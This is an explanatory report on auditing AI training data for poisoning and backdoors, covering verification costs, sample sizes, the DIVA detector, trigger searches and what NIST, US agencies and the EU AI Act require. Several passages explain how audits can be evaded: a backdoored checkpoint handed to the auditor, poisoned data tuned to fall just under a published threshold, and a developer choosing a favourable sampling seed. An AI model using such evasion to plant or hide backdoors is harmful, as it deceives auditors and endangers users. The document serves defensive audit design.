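| Random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion parameters, one machine | 10–13% |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA steps (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the ordinary step |
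| Sampled zero-knowledge proof (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Not yet built | 2–10% for the developer, estimated |

The estimate in the last row assumes a model with 405 billion parameters and a budget of $100 million. Its source projects that a usable prototype will take about three years and lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients, at a realistic scale.

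### What a verifier has to fix for each measure

Once an auditor has the committed data, the remaining question is whether two people who compute the same measure get the same number.

| Measure | What the verifier has to fix |
| --- | --- |
| Count or altered fraction | The reference version, the unit (example, document or token) and the tokenizer |
| Edit distance or file difference | The rule for matching examples, the text format, the convention for replacements and the compressor |
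| Divergence | The representation, such as n-grams or one version of an embedding model, and the random sample |
| Gradient distance | The checkpoint, the loss, the parameters included, the random projection and the numerical precision |
| Activation distance | The checkpoint, the layer, the prompts that define the trait and the seed for the model's own responses |
| Influence estimate | Everything needed for gradients, plus the behaviour, the damping and the curvature approximation |
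| Bits learned | The starting model, the order of the examples and the training settings |
| Partition certificate | The hash that divides the data, and the settings and seeds for every model |

Counts and file differences are by far the easiest measures to reproduce, because any auditor with both versions gets the same value, but they provide little information about how a model trained on the dataset will behave. N-gram divergences are almost as easy to reproduce and have the same weakness.

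For measures that use a model, the choice of checkpoint can determine the result. Suppose a dishonest developer gives the auditor the weights (0, 1) for computing gradients. This model predicts zero on every clean row of the toy regression, as the clean model does. But it already contains the backdoor, so it fits the altered rows of edit A perfectly. The change in the mean gradient is zero for edit A and 0.0141 for the harmless edit B. An auditor who followed the formula correctly would pass the backdoor and reject the harmless edit. The developer therefore has to commit to the checkpoint too, and prove where it came from.

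Influence estimates have the same problem and also depend heavily on the damping. MAGIC has no damping, but recomputing its values requires repeating the entire training run with the same seed and data order.

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds the 1 before subtracting, and 1 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that forcing a fixed order slows training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Without a fixed order, the auditor needs a tolerance that is larger than the rounding noise but smaller than the effect of the alteration, and such a tolerance may not exist if ε is very small.

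Most developers won't give an auditor their weights. The two sides could agree to use a public open-weight model instead, so that anyone could repeat the measurement. The result would be a weaker prediction of how the data affects the developer's own model, because the same data can affect two models very differently.

### How many examples to sample

An auditor with the committed data and its clean counterpart can compare every hash and doesn't need to sample. Without the counterpart, the auditor may have to draw examples at random and inspect them. If the altered fraction is ε, the chance that n independent draws all miss the altered examples is (1 − ε)^n. Drawing at least one with 95% probability therefore takes

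n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

which is roughly 3/ε when ε is small.

| Altered fraction | Draws needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.0035% (tokens, OATML's smallest standard dataset) | about 86,000 |
| 0.00016% (tokens, OATML's largest dataset) | about 1.9 million |

A computer can draw 1.9 million tokens quickly, but these numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every altered token, and nobody can do that by looking at single tokens out of context. An auditor who recognises only one altered example in ten needs about ten times as many draws.

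Sampling whole documents is more realistic. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 altered documents, the auditor has to sample about 1.2% of all the documents, whatever the dataset's size. The auditor's work therefore grows in proportion to the dataset, while the number of altered documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly changes.

A sample that contains nothing suspicious is also weak evidence that the dataset is clean. Finding no altered tokens in 299 draws shows with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 1%. In OATML's largest dataset, 1% would be 2.6 billion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the backdoor needed.

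The developer must not be able to choose the sample. When ε is 1%, about one in twenty random samples of 299 examples contains no altered example, so a developer who can try different seeds will find a clean-looking sample after about twenty attempts. In the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor therefore keeps the seed secret until the developer can no longer change the records.

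### When there is no clean counterpart

DIVA, a method from Chang, Dost and colleagues (2023), in *Poison is Not Traceless*, estimates what the clean counterpart would have been like. It compares a classifier's observed accuracy on the suspicious data with an estimate of its accuracy on clean data:

1. Collect many other datasets and make poisoned versions of each, with different shares of wrong labels.
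2. Describe every version with more than twenty measures of how hard the classification task is, such as how much the classes overlap.
3. Train a model to predict accuracy on clean test data from these measures.
4. Apply it to the suspicious dataset, and flag the dataset if the observed accuracy exceeds the estimate by more than a threshold.

The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed keeps accuracy on the poisoned data high while accuracy on clean data falls. The difference between the two accuracies measures the damage rather than the number of altered examples, as it should. Anyone with the dataset and the published prediction model can recompute it without a clean sample or the developer's own model.

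The threshold is the weak point. Chang and colleagues suggest setting it to a percentage of the observed accuracy. If the user tolerates 5% and the classifier gets 90% right, the threshold is 4.5 percentage points. But on ten real datasets, the typical error of the estimate was between 10 and 12 points, depending on the attack, so a single estimate can't reliably detect a gap of 4.5 points. In their experiments, they instead set the threshold so that 98% of clean datasets passed, and found that hard and easy datasets need different thresholds. False alarms also rose as ordinary label noise increased.

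The DIVA paper tests its method only on two-class tasks with flipped labels. It treats an attack that leaves clean accuracy high as a failed attack that doesn't need detecting, but a good backdoor also leaves clean accuracy high. DIVA could still be useful for screening user-submitted labels, where the main worry is attacks that lower clean accuracy.

A small trusted sample makes the problem easier. The test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* detects even subtle attacks with correct labels, and the paper recommends it for keeping a clean dataset clean as new data arrives. The test suits a developer who reviews each delivery from a supplier better than an auditor who arrives after the same people have held both the trusted sample and the new data for a year.

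An auditor who has only the finished model has no dataset to measure. Hughes and colleagues tested this situation, assuming that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about. They added candidate words to prompts, ranked the words by attack success, and found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But their list of about 24,000 random tokens always included the trigger, which a real auditor couldn't guarantee, and a trigger can also be a phrase or a style of writing. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger, and no method reliably exposed every backdoor.

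### Thresholds that become known

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that altered data has survived filters whose operators knew how the attack worked. An attacker who knows the filter has an even greater advantage, and anyone can learn a published threshold. If a company rejects every delivery whose divergence from the reference exceeds 0.01, a careful attacker will deliver data that scores 0.009. The company's past experience with deliveries below 0.01 then no longer applies, because nobody had chosen those deliveries to pass the test.

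A certified bound avoids this problem, because it covers every alteration below the threshold.

Davidson's note suggests that a company could instead restrict knowledge of its data filters if it turns out that attackers can practise against them. This secrecy may work well against suppliers and most employees. But a measure that only the developer knows fails the first condition for an audit, because no outsider can recompute it. Secrecy also doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, which knows its own filters.

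An auditor can get some of the benefit of secrecy by committing to a test without revealing it. The auditor publishes a hash of the formula, the sample seed or the test prompts, waits until the developer has committed to the data and the model, and then reveals what was hashed. Anyone can then check that the auditor didn't change the test. Each test works only once this way, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones. Random seeds are easy to replace, but a new measure that predicts behaviour would take months of research.

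### What guidance and law ask for

Official guidance concentrates on records and integrity. The NIST taxonomy of attacks recommends published hashes for datasets but sets no unit or limit for how far a dataset may depart from its clean version. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI data security. It recommends tracking where data comes from, checking it with hashes, and authenticating changes with digital signatures. These are the first steps of the audit described here, but the advice doesn't include a measure of departure either.

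The EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks, which manipulate the training data. Their datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, but a summary of a web crawl would probably be the same with or without 250 poisoned documents. None of these provisions specifies how much manipulation is too much or how to measure it.

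The Act does set a threshold for computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement relies on developers' own reports, because no technical method for verifying a training run is in use. A legal limit on altered examples would have the same problem, and the auditor would also need a reference version of the dataset to count the alterations against.
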